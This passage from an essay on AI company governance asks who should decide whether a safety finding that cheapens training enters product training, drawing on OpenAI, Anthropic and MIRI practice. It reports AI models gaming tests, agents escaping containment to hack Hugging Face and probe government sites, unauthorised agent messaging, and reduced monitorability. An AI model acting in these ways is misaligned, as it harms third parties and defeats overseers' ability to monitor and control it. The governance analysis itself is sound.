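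Soares argued that nobody could predict which insights about alignment would also advance capabilities. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computation faster, so publishing it would be harmless. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the neural networks that can. A theory of alignment might resemble either, and Soares saw this as a reason to delay releases, perhaps for a very long time. The argument favours caution, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that discoverers understand a finding best, because MIRI's own researchers could not tell which kind they had. The invented method is an easier case because the team has measured the saving.

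Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers at MIRI had been shying away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet worked out. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said there would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. The policy let them have an idea first and judge its dangers before sharing it widely. MIRI expected the policy to bring less outside feedback, weaker collaboration, and more trouble finding staff and donors.

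Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, saw some value in MIRI's attempt to withhold its research because it would generate data on what happens when a research organisation does this. It has generated little that outsiders can use because they cannot examine the unreleased results. MIRI shifted its focus to policy and public outreach in 2024. It also had no commercial products, so it never had to decide whether to use a finding to train one.

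Anthropic has to decide what to do with safety findings that also make its models more capable, but the procedure its staff have described is for deciding what to publish. After the company set out its core views on safety in 2023, a reader pointed to Hyena, a design from a Stanford laboratory for models that handle long texts with much less computation. Its designers had credited research on the inner workings of neural networks, including Anthropic's, as an inspiration. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company does not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

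Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish. The company does not appear to have said since then who conducts the review, who makes the final decision, or whether the review also covers the use of a finding in its own products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no section on the review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored an earlier version of that policy at 90% for sharing information with other companies and governments, but only 50% for telling outsiders how the company's governance is structured. So safety researchers may decide what Anthropic publishes, or they may only advise.

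Outside observers have also wondered whether the review holds back harmless work. Few people know enough to judge a borderline paper, and a busy researcher may start the next project rather than take the last one through review. If so, some safety findings stay secret even though nobody decided they should.

### Slow consent and a powerful coordinator

Readers of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* on the forum LessWrong mostly worried about how it would work day to day. One reader, who works at Lightcone, which runs the forum, opposed requiring everyone to agree and preferred to give each decision a single owner, perhaps with a veto for a set number of colleagues. Another commenter noted that secrecy becomes harder to relax as more people learn the secret. By Conjecture's own arithmetic, if 30 people are each 95% likely to agree to wider sharing, the chance that they all agree is 21%,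 the same as the chance that 30 people all keep a secret when each is 95% likely to keep it.

Critics also argued that a coordinator with "massive power" over a project but little contact with it tends to slow it down, and that a chief executive who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss the company's strategy with. They suggested letting a second person know everything and setting deadlines, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator. They also wanted the trusted outsiders to promise an answer within about a month.

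These are sensible repairs, but they don't help if the six people who know about the method have misjudged it. A colleague who would have spotted the mistake can't do so if the method is secret, but may not examine it even if it is published. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot coded by one person, but it suggests that a team loses less outside criticism by keeping quiet than one might expect. Navaie recommends putting at least one independent reviewer on every committee that withholds a result, which would add one more name to the invented team's list.

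### How well the discoverers understand the finding

The argument from knowledge is weaker when AI agents do the research. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a fictional director of safety research whose teams run hundreds of experiments through AI agents. The director reads progress reports written by the company's strongest internal model and trusts them because the model's early predictions were good. The director then cuts back a promising safety programme in the false belief that it has a fundamental flaw.

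The team in the invented example is in a similar position. If agents tried the variations and wrote up the results, the researchers may know the method mainly from a summary, as an executive would. They are better qualified than anyone in management to rerun the key experiments and read the code, but they would have to do so before they could claim to understand the method best.

### Pay, compute and the company's consent

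Safety researchers are not independent of the company. Many hold its shares, and all rely on executives for promotion and for the compute their experiments need. In a 2024 article listed under gwern.net's *‘AI safety’ tag*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to work on the most dangerous kind of AI and, according to sources, never delivered it. A team in that position might hesitate to refuse its executives a 20% saving. The team also has its own reasons to want the method used, since people who have spent months on a fix see its adoption as success.

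*Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares the independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to place inside the company with bank supervisors, on whom Anthropic says it models the plan. The bank does not pay its supervisors, and they can move from a question to a warning to a binding order. A safety team on the company's payroll has neither advantage. Supporters of letting safety researchers decide usually reply that executives have more at stake in the product, which may be a reason to prefer the researchers but does not make them neutral.

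Any right the team has to decide also depends on the company, which owns the finding. Conjecture's rules could work because its chief executive adopted and administered them. If a safety team at a larger company wrote the same rules for itself, an executive could order it to hand the method over, and the researchers would have little legal ground for refusing. The company could adopt a policy that delegates the decision to the team. But it could take the decision back, and it would be most tempted to do so over the findings worth the most money.

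Refusing has drawbacks even when the team's right to decide is secure. If the team withholds the invented method from product training, the next model will be trained the old way and will keep gaming its tests. The team will have left the company's products less safe than they could have been, to slow progress by about two months at most. Executives may also stop asking a team for help if its best results never reach a product. But a team that approves everything to stay influential gains little from its right to decide, so it would have to withhold only findings with multipliers much larger than 1.25.

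### A delay, or a right to written reasons

Most of these objections apply to a full decision right, which would let the team keep the method out of products permanently. A right to delay is easier to defend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes one for a government-run project to build human-level AI. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated senior contact. They would then have to justify the halt, perhaps in a report within the hour. Each extension would need approval from someone more senior, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota's assembly workers can similarly stop the production line by pulling a cable. The paper acknowledges that someone could use a halt for sabotage, but says that requiring senior approval early should limit the damage.

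A new training method is rarely an emergency, so a company could allow a delay of weeks instead of hours. Suppose the safety team could keep the method out of product training for six weeks. It might use the time to check that models trained this way have stopped cheating and have not just learned to hide it. If no large training run is due to start in those weeks, the delay costs almost nothing. If a $1 billion run is due, the company has to start late or give up the $200 million the method would save.

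Anthropic has accepted a delay of that length for a whole model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed a release by six weeks in November 2026 so that researchers could develop new protections. Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A safety team with the right to delay would not need his agreement.

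A right to written reasons is even less burdensome. Under Navaie's procedure, a committee that wants to withhold a research result must sign a form stating who could misuse the result, how likely and how serious the harm would be, what precautions could reduce it, how far to restrict access, and when to reconsider. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records who signed, and appeals go to a second committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision. This procedure puts the burden of proof on the people who want secrecy, whereas Conjecture put it on a coordinator who refuses secrecy.

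Navaie designed the form for publication, but a company could adapt it to product training. An executive who wanted to use the invented method against the safety team's advice would have to sign a statement giving the expected harm, the precautions and a date to revisit the decision. The executive could still go ahead, but a board could review the statement.

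## The case for letting executives decide

If a safety team can only delay the new method or demand written reasons, an executive still makes the final decision. Supporters think this is right, and not just a result of who controls the budget, because a decision that affects the whole company should be made by someone accountable for the whole company.

### A safety method has to be used

A safety method protects people only when a company trains models with it, and companies badly want methods like the one in the invented example. OpenAI warned in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access would become more serious as models learned skills such as hacking. It was therefore applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, partly to stop models from exploiting weaknesses in how it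 scores them.

The invented method fixes a known fault, so keeping it out of product training because it also saves compute would leave that fault in the next models.

On this view, the saving also helps safety. A safety method that makes training more expensive has to be defended at every budget meeting, whereas even teams with no interest in safety will adopt one that makes training cheaper. But this argument only supports using the fix. It doesn't settle whether the company should spend the saved $200 million on a more capable model, which is the part that worries people.

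### One person who can see all the effects

The safety team knows what the method does to a model, but it may not know when the next large training run starts, what customers are waiting for, or how close rivals are to the same idea. Executives have this information, and they can also make trade-offs that nobody else in the company can.

For example, OpenAI estimated in August that its new system for monitoring models uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it). Suppose the company in the invented example trains its planned model for $800 million instead of $1 billion, and spends half of the $800 million on inference that it ought to monitor. Monitoring would add 20% of $400 million, or $80 million, for a total of $880 million. The company would get the fix, the monitoring and the model it had planned, and would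 still have $120 million left. A safety team could suggest this, but only someone with authority over the training budget could do it.

Executives also weigh competition. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down while others did not, it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. By this argument, a company that refused the invented method's 1.25 multiplier would fall slightly behind, and after refusing ten such multipliers it might no longer be training the models that most need safety research.

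This argument is flawed because it justifies accepting nearly every gain in capability. An executive persuaded by it has a reason to use the invented method before looking at any details, and would have the same reason if the method had no safety benefit. The argument supports restraint only when the company is far enough ahead to wait.

Executives can also see all the effects and still misjudge them. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman concedes that OpenAI underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, even though, as its president, he had about as wide a view of the company as anyone.

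### Speed, and the risk of a veto

One person can decide in an afternoon, without waiting for a committee to meet and agree. Requiring every project member to consent, as Conjecture's rule does, can be especially slow. A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible, because members of a committee can each say they had doubts.

However, speed matters most in emergencies, and OpenAI leaves those to the people closest to the work rather than to executives. Under its August rules, the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity themselves. Decisions about a new training method are much less urgent.

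The argument against giving the safety team a veto over the use of its own findings in product training is that the team could end up with fewer and fewer findings to veto. Suppose it blocks two of them. The head of product still needs models that don't cheat on their tests, so the next project on test-gaming goes to the capability researchers, whose findings the safety team can't block. They may well discover the same method. If they do, the company uses it anyway, but the people who checked whether it really stops the cheating were mainly looking for the saving.

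This prediction is based on incentives, and it applies more to a veto than to advice. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security concerns its researchers had voiced. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. The researchers evidently influenced the decision without any published right to block the release.

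### Judgement instead of fixed rules

A company could try to limit its executives by setting a rule in advance, such as requiring a board vote before any safety finding with a multiplier above 1.2 enters product training. Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests why such a rule could go wrong.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific precautions to specific levels of capability, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it reached a level without the precautions in place. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite, which removed most of these requirements. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

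The first argument for the rewrite is that AI is hard to predict. A company that binds itself years ahead has to guess which precautions will matter, and a bad guess can force it to spend heavily on something that hardly reduces the risk. Strict rules can also distort the evidence. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a pause, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

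A rule about multipliers would have the same weakness. Measured savings vary with the size of the experimental model and the choice of test, so a team that wanted to avoid the board could probably find a fair-looking comparison that gave a multiplier of 1.19. It could also choose not to measure the saving.

This is a good argument against a rigid threshold, but it doesn't show that executives should be the ones to decide. A board or a safety team could also use judgement when the finding arrives. Critics also dislike how the flexibility came about. One of them, thezvi, counts a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned. If a company can drop a rule once it becomes burdensome, the rule always depended on its leaders' judgement.

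### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in the summer and autumn of 2026, which is the best evidence that executives will sometimes give up commercial advantage for safety.

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks in which they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could restart. On August 7 it determined that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the hack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI voluntarily told the government that it would delay Astra's release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*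 (2026).

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, but it did not say when the pause took place. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and it gave no restart date. Many tasks involving Astra were also still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra began reaching customers in early September, about a month after OpenAI had raised the alarm about it.

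The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. It resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not restart the model that had caused the incident and planned a fresh run instead. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the pause as 11 days, counting from the incident, though it was six days from the announcement.

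### Who decided, and how freely

OpenAI has not said who ordered either pause, and its August statement uses "we" throughout. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI wanted the whole field to coordinate on safety standards but would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported. Under the Preparedness Framework, such decisions belong to the chief executive or a delegate, so the executives presumably ordered the pauses or at least agreed to them. But someone who favors a single accountable decider would want the public to know who that person was.

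Forlini notes that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold, so the executives did not act purely on their own judgement. The August slowdown is therefore partly evidence for written rules, and for a kind of rule that Anthropic had given up six months earlier. But the same executives can change the rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in it.

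The September pause is better evidence of discretion, because no report ties it to a threshold. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure by then. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down, and that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on federal websites. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that employees had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Leaving training hardware idle may have been less of a sacrifice then than usual.

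The pauses may still have been sincere. OpenAI could have done less, and it said its new security standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research. The pauses show that executives can stop profitable work when the danger is obvious and many people are watching.

### The compute that OpenAI promised its safety team

OpenAI's record is worse on a promise it made when there was no emergency. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

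The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. A few days later the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but his reply did not settle how much compute the team had received.

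The wording of the pledge made it hard to check. It promised a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' compute grows quickly. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, OpenAI could have kept the pledge exactly as worded while the team's share of the company's compute fell from 20% to about 7% after one year and about 2% after two. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI did not keep the pledge even as worded.

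The executives in this case had the wide view that supporters of executive control value, since they could see what both the safety team and the products needed. When the two competed for the same chips, the executives apparently favored the products. That choice may have been defensible, since OpenAI was also struggling to serve its customers. But nobody outside the leadership could judge it, because the leadership never published its reasons.

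### A finding that raises no alarm

The invented method looks more like the compute pledge than the pauses. When a safety team discovers a cheaper way to train, no outside company gets hacked and no lawmaker asks about it. OpenAI's monitoring can page three teams when a model does something suspicious, but there is no reason for it to page anyone about a multiplier of 1.25.

Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company's requirements for safe development vary with the level of risk it sees, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is a sensible way to allocate limited attention. It also means the company will place few requirements on a finding whose risk is small and delayed, even if it makes ten such findings in a year.

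Withholding the invented method would also set a company back further than the pauses did. At the pace of progress that Amodei described, the method is worth about eight weeks of progress. A company that kept it out of product training would lose roughly four times as much ground as it would in a complete two-week halt, and OpenAI's August pause was far from complete. OpenAI could also say that it would end its pause once it had better safeguards, and then build them. When a finding's only drawback is that it makes models more capable, there is no similar problem to fix, so an executive who withholds it from product training has no obvious point at which to reverse the decision.

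The case for the executives is stronger here than with the compute pledge, because the Superalignment team competed with products for chips, whereas the invented method helps both safety and products. Executives will want the fix for test-gaming and will probably adopt it faster than anyone else would. Their judgement is in doubt only on how to use the saving. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about that choice, because in both the company was responding to harm that had already happened or to a model it already considered dangerous.

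### Holding executives to written reasons

Supporters of executive control can accept most of this and reply that executives should keep the decision but have to explain it. When Anthropic announced its rewritten policy, it said it wanted to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. A company could ask its executives for the same transparency and accountability when they decide what to do with a single finding.

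The signed statement adapted from Navaie's form would suit the invented method if the signer also had to state how large the saving is, who measured it, whether the fix still works on bigger models and what the company will do with the money. Writing it would take an hour or two, which is little work when the saving is $200 million.

Written reasons also avoid the main fault of a fixed threshold. Recording that a method cuts training costs by 20% does not trigger a pause or a vote, so executives are less tempted to understate the figure. The duty to explain can also change the decision, because signing a statement that the company planned to spend the saving on a bigger model is harder than letting that happen by default.

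The reply works only if the reasons are specific enough to check. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Almost any improvement would satisfy that condition, and the company judged its own confidence. The 2023 pledge included a number but was still hard to verify, because the number was a share of something that kept growing. In a useful entry for the invented method, the company would say that it will spend no more than $800 million on the run and will review the decision on a stated date. If the run then costs $1 billion, anyone with access to the accounts can ask the executive why.

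## The case for letting boards and trusts decide

Supporters of board control want the decision made by people who have the authority to refuse and no personal reason to agree. Inside the company, only directors can ask an executive why a training run cost $1 billion instead of $800 million and replace the executive if they dislike the answer. Some of the people above the executives also have no financial stake in the company, so they would gain nothing from the $200 million that the invented method saves.

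Supporters of letting boards and trusts decide can also argue that boards are better suited to setting policy than to judging experiments, and that a company's standing practice for these findings matters more than its decision on any single one.

### What directors may do, and whose interests they serve

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts their business under the direction of their boards. A board normally leaves daily decisions to executives, but it appoints them, can dismiss them, and can make any decision itself. If the directors voted to keep the invented method out of product training, the executives would have to comply. A director may also inspect company records, which could include the safety team's experiment logs, for purposes reasonably related to the job.

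Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). If they do both, courts rarely second-guess the decision. A board that studied the method would probably be safe in court whether it gave up the $200 million or took it.

Courts are less lenient with directors who make no effort to stay informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Judges have mostly applied this duty to monitor to violations of the law, and a cheaper training method doesn't violate any law. Still, the duty gives directors of an AI company a reason to set up a way to hear about dangerous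 research.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a form that lets directors weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each gets, so directors could refuse the saving because they think faster progress is bad for the public, or accept it because revenue from better models funds safety research. Only stockholders can sue over the balance. Anthropic argued, when explaining why it also wanted a trust, that the legal form permits this balancing but does not make directors accountable to the public.

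OpenAI's directors have a narrower rule for safety and security issues. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), they may consider only the company's mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI accepted the rule in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure.

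That rule is hard to apply to the invented method. Stopping models from cheating is plainly a safety issue, but spending $200 million less on training looks like an ordinary budget matter, on which directors may consider stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". Whoever classifies the finding therefore decides whether the directors may consider the savings.

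### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). They were Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five if none of the others has left.

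The OpenAI Foundation noted in announcing the appointment that Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method is the best-known safety finding that also had great commercial value, so the committee now includes someone who has seen firsthand what such a finding can lead to.

Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board, though both may observe meetings of the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation-only directors. Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only one. Overlap between the boards matters because a director who sits on both has to supervise decisions they may have helped make.

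OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power on paper than the company's Preparedness Framework suggests, because the framework predates the restructuring. Under the California memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract has to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent one. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

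Training a model is part of developing it, so the SSC could plausibly insist on approving the invented method before the company used it in product training. The company could reply that a choice between training algorithms is not a safety and security practice. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the contract.

A less noticed but possibly more useful clause requires the company to give the Foundation access to the staff, advanced research and intellectual property it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could ask the Foundation to use this clause to get a list of every safety finding that had also made training cheaper, rather than wait for an executive to mention one.

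The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. This is good evidence that a board committee can hold up a product without a crisis, though Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the delays happened. In each case a finished model was waiting for review, which would not be true of a new training method.

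### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its financially independent people one level above the board, in a trust that chooses directors. The LTBT has five positions, four of which were filled in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

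The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose their successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they elect four of the company's seven directors through a special share.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left that majority in place but changed who elects the other three directors. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of them and outside investors with preferred shares elected one. Now a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to fill all three seats. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the way the public votes. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

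Anthropic's voting structure protects directors from investors who want more profit. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but Zinner notes that their shares carry no vote on general matters. If the board turned down the saving from the hypothetical method, neither could vote against a director for it. The founders could, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. The listing therefore made the board more independent of outside investors but not of management.

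The trustees would have no vote on the method. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, although Anthropic's safety policy does require their approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Otherwise they can advise the company and, if it ignores them, replace the directors they elected, which is a drastic response to a method worth about two months of progress.

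The trust's majority on the board can also disappear through a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that a seat reserved for the trust had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided if the board had split evenly over the invented method that month.

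Stockholders may be able to override the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time, on the reasoning that commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful. In October 2026 loops wrote that the trust agreement was still not public, so outsiders could not check the details.

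In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the trustees are safest in a dispute with outside investors and weakest when the founders and staff unite against them. The founders and staff could easily unite over a cheaper training method, since the people who built it would want to use it.

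Google DeepMind has no equivalent of either body. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary Delaware corporation whose two founders hold a majority of the votes.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had nearly everything that supporters of board control ask for. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its independent directors held no shares. On November 17, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their announcement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples.

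In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The journalist Keach Hagey described one such case in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. A director learned of the test from an employee while leaving a long board meeting.

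OpenAI's later leadership disputes that Altman was dismissed over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for a new board and, according to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, found a breakdown in trust. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused the dismissal, and it concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who catch a chief executive misreporting safety approvals may stop trusting that person without thinking any particular product is dangerous.

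Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. No court had overturned the decision, and WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but they could not run the company without its staff.

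A board that kept one method out of product training would face much less resistance than one that dismissed a popular leader, because nobody would have to choose between that leader and the directors. The SSC's delays show that staff and executives will accept smaller interventions. However, executives follow a board's orders partly because it can dismiss them, and AI executives have all seen how badly that went at OpenAI.

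### The reported letter about Q*

On November 22, 2023, the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before it dismissed him. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the letter warned of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, and that it was one of several grievances behind the dismissal. Some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. With vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain math problems, though only at the level of grade-school students.

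Reuters had not seen the letter, and its authors did not respond to questions. The Verge soon cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Altman later called the reports an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the project was real but not that anyone wrote to the board about it.

WilmerHale's findings and Sutskever's October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit both fit The Verge's account better. Sutskever confirmed writing a 52-page memo to the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it in a form that would disappear after reading because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The best-documented message from a researcher to that board was therefore about Altman's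 honesty, and no public evidence confirms that the board received one about a discovery.

Even so, the Q* story is the nearest known case of researchers escalating a finding to a board. Q* was a capability finding rather than a safety one, but directors would have had the same difficulty judging its importance. Solving grade-school maths problems does not sound important, but Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had become Strawberry, OpenAI's effort to make models reason through hard problems, and two months later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Any directors who had received a letter about Q* in 2023 would have needed a specialist to tell them whether it was alarmist.

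### What reaches the boardroom

Directors can decide what to do with a safety finding between board meetings. Delaware law lets a board act by written consent if every director agrees, which is how OpenAI's nonprofit board set out the SSC's powers in September 2024. A small committee can confer by phone in a day. Critics of board control argue that directors meet too rarely to supervise research. If a board meets every three months and the safety team finishes its experiments at a random time, the finding waits about six and a half weeks on average, and up to thirteen, for the next meeting. That wait would be a problem only if the company insisted on putting each finding before the full board.

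The objection that directors depend on management for information is harder to answer. The SSC consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. Before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages when they weren't supposed to be able to. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the SSC. At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The SSC is part of the Foundation's board, and it may find it difficult to supervise safety if that board's chairman thinks of safety as the company's job.

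One rumour involves a decision much like the one about the invented method. Not For Private Gain repeats a claim that OpenAI built Astra with a new technique that makes the model smarter and cheaper but harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed a week earlier, mention working on the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models. The drop meant that people could learn less about what a model was doing from its written reasoning. The researchers do not name the cause. If the rumour is true, somebody at OpenAI chose a training method that made the model more capable but less safe, and no public record shows whether the SSC approved.

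Researchers could tell directors about such choices themselves. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the SSC among others, but they wrote it after losing their jobs, to defend their conduct and to warn that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. The reasons for their dismissal are disputed. Whatever the reasons, direct contact with the board helps only if staff can use it while they still work at the company and have access to the findings.

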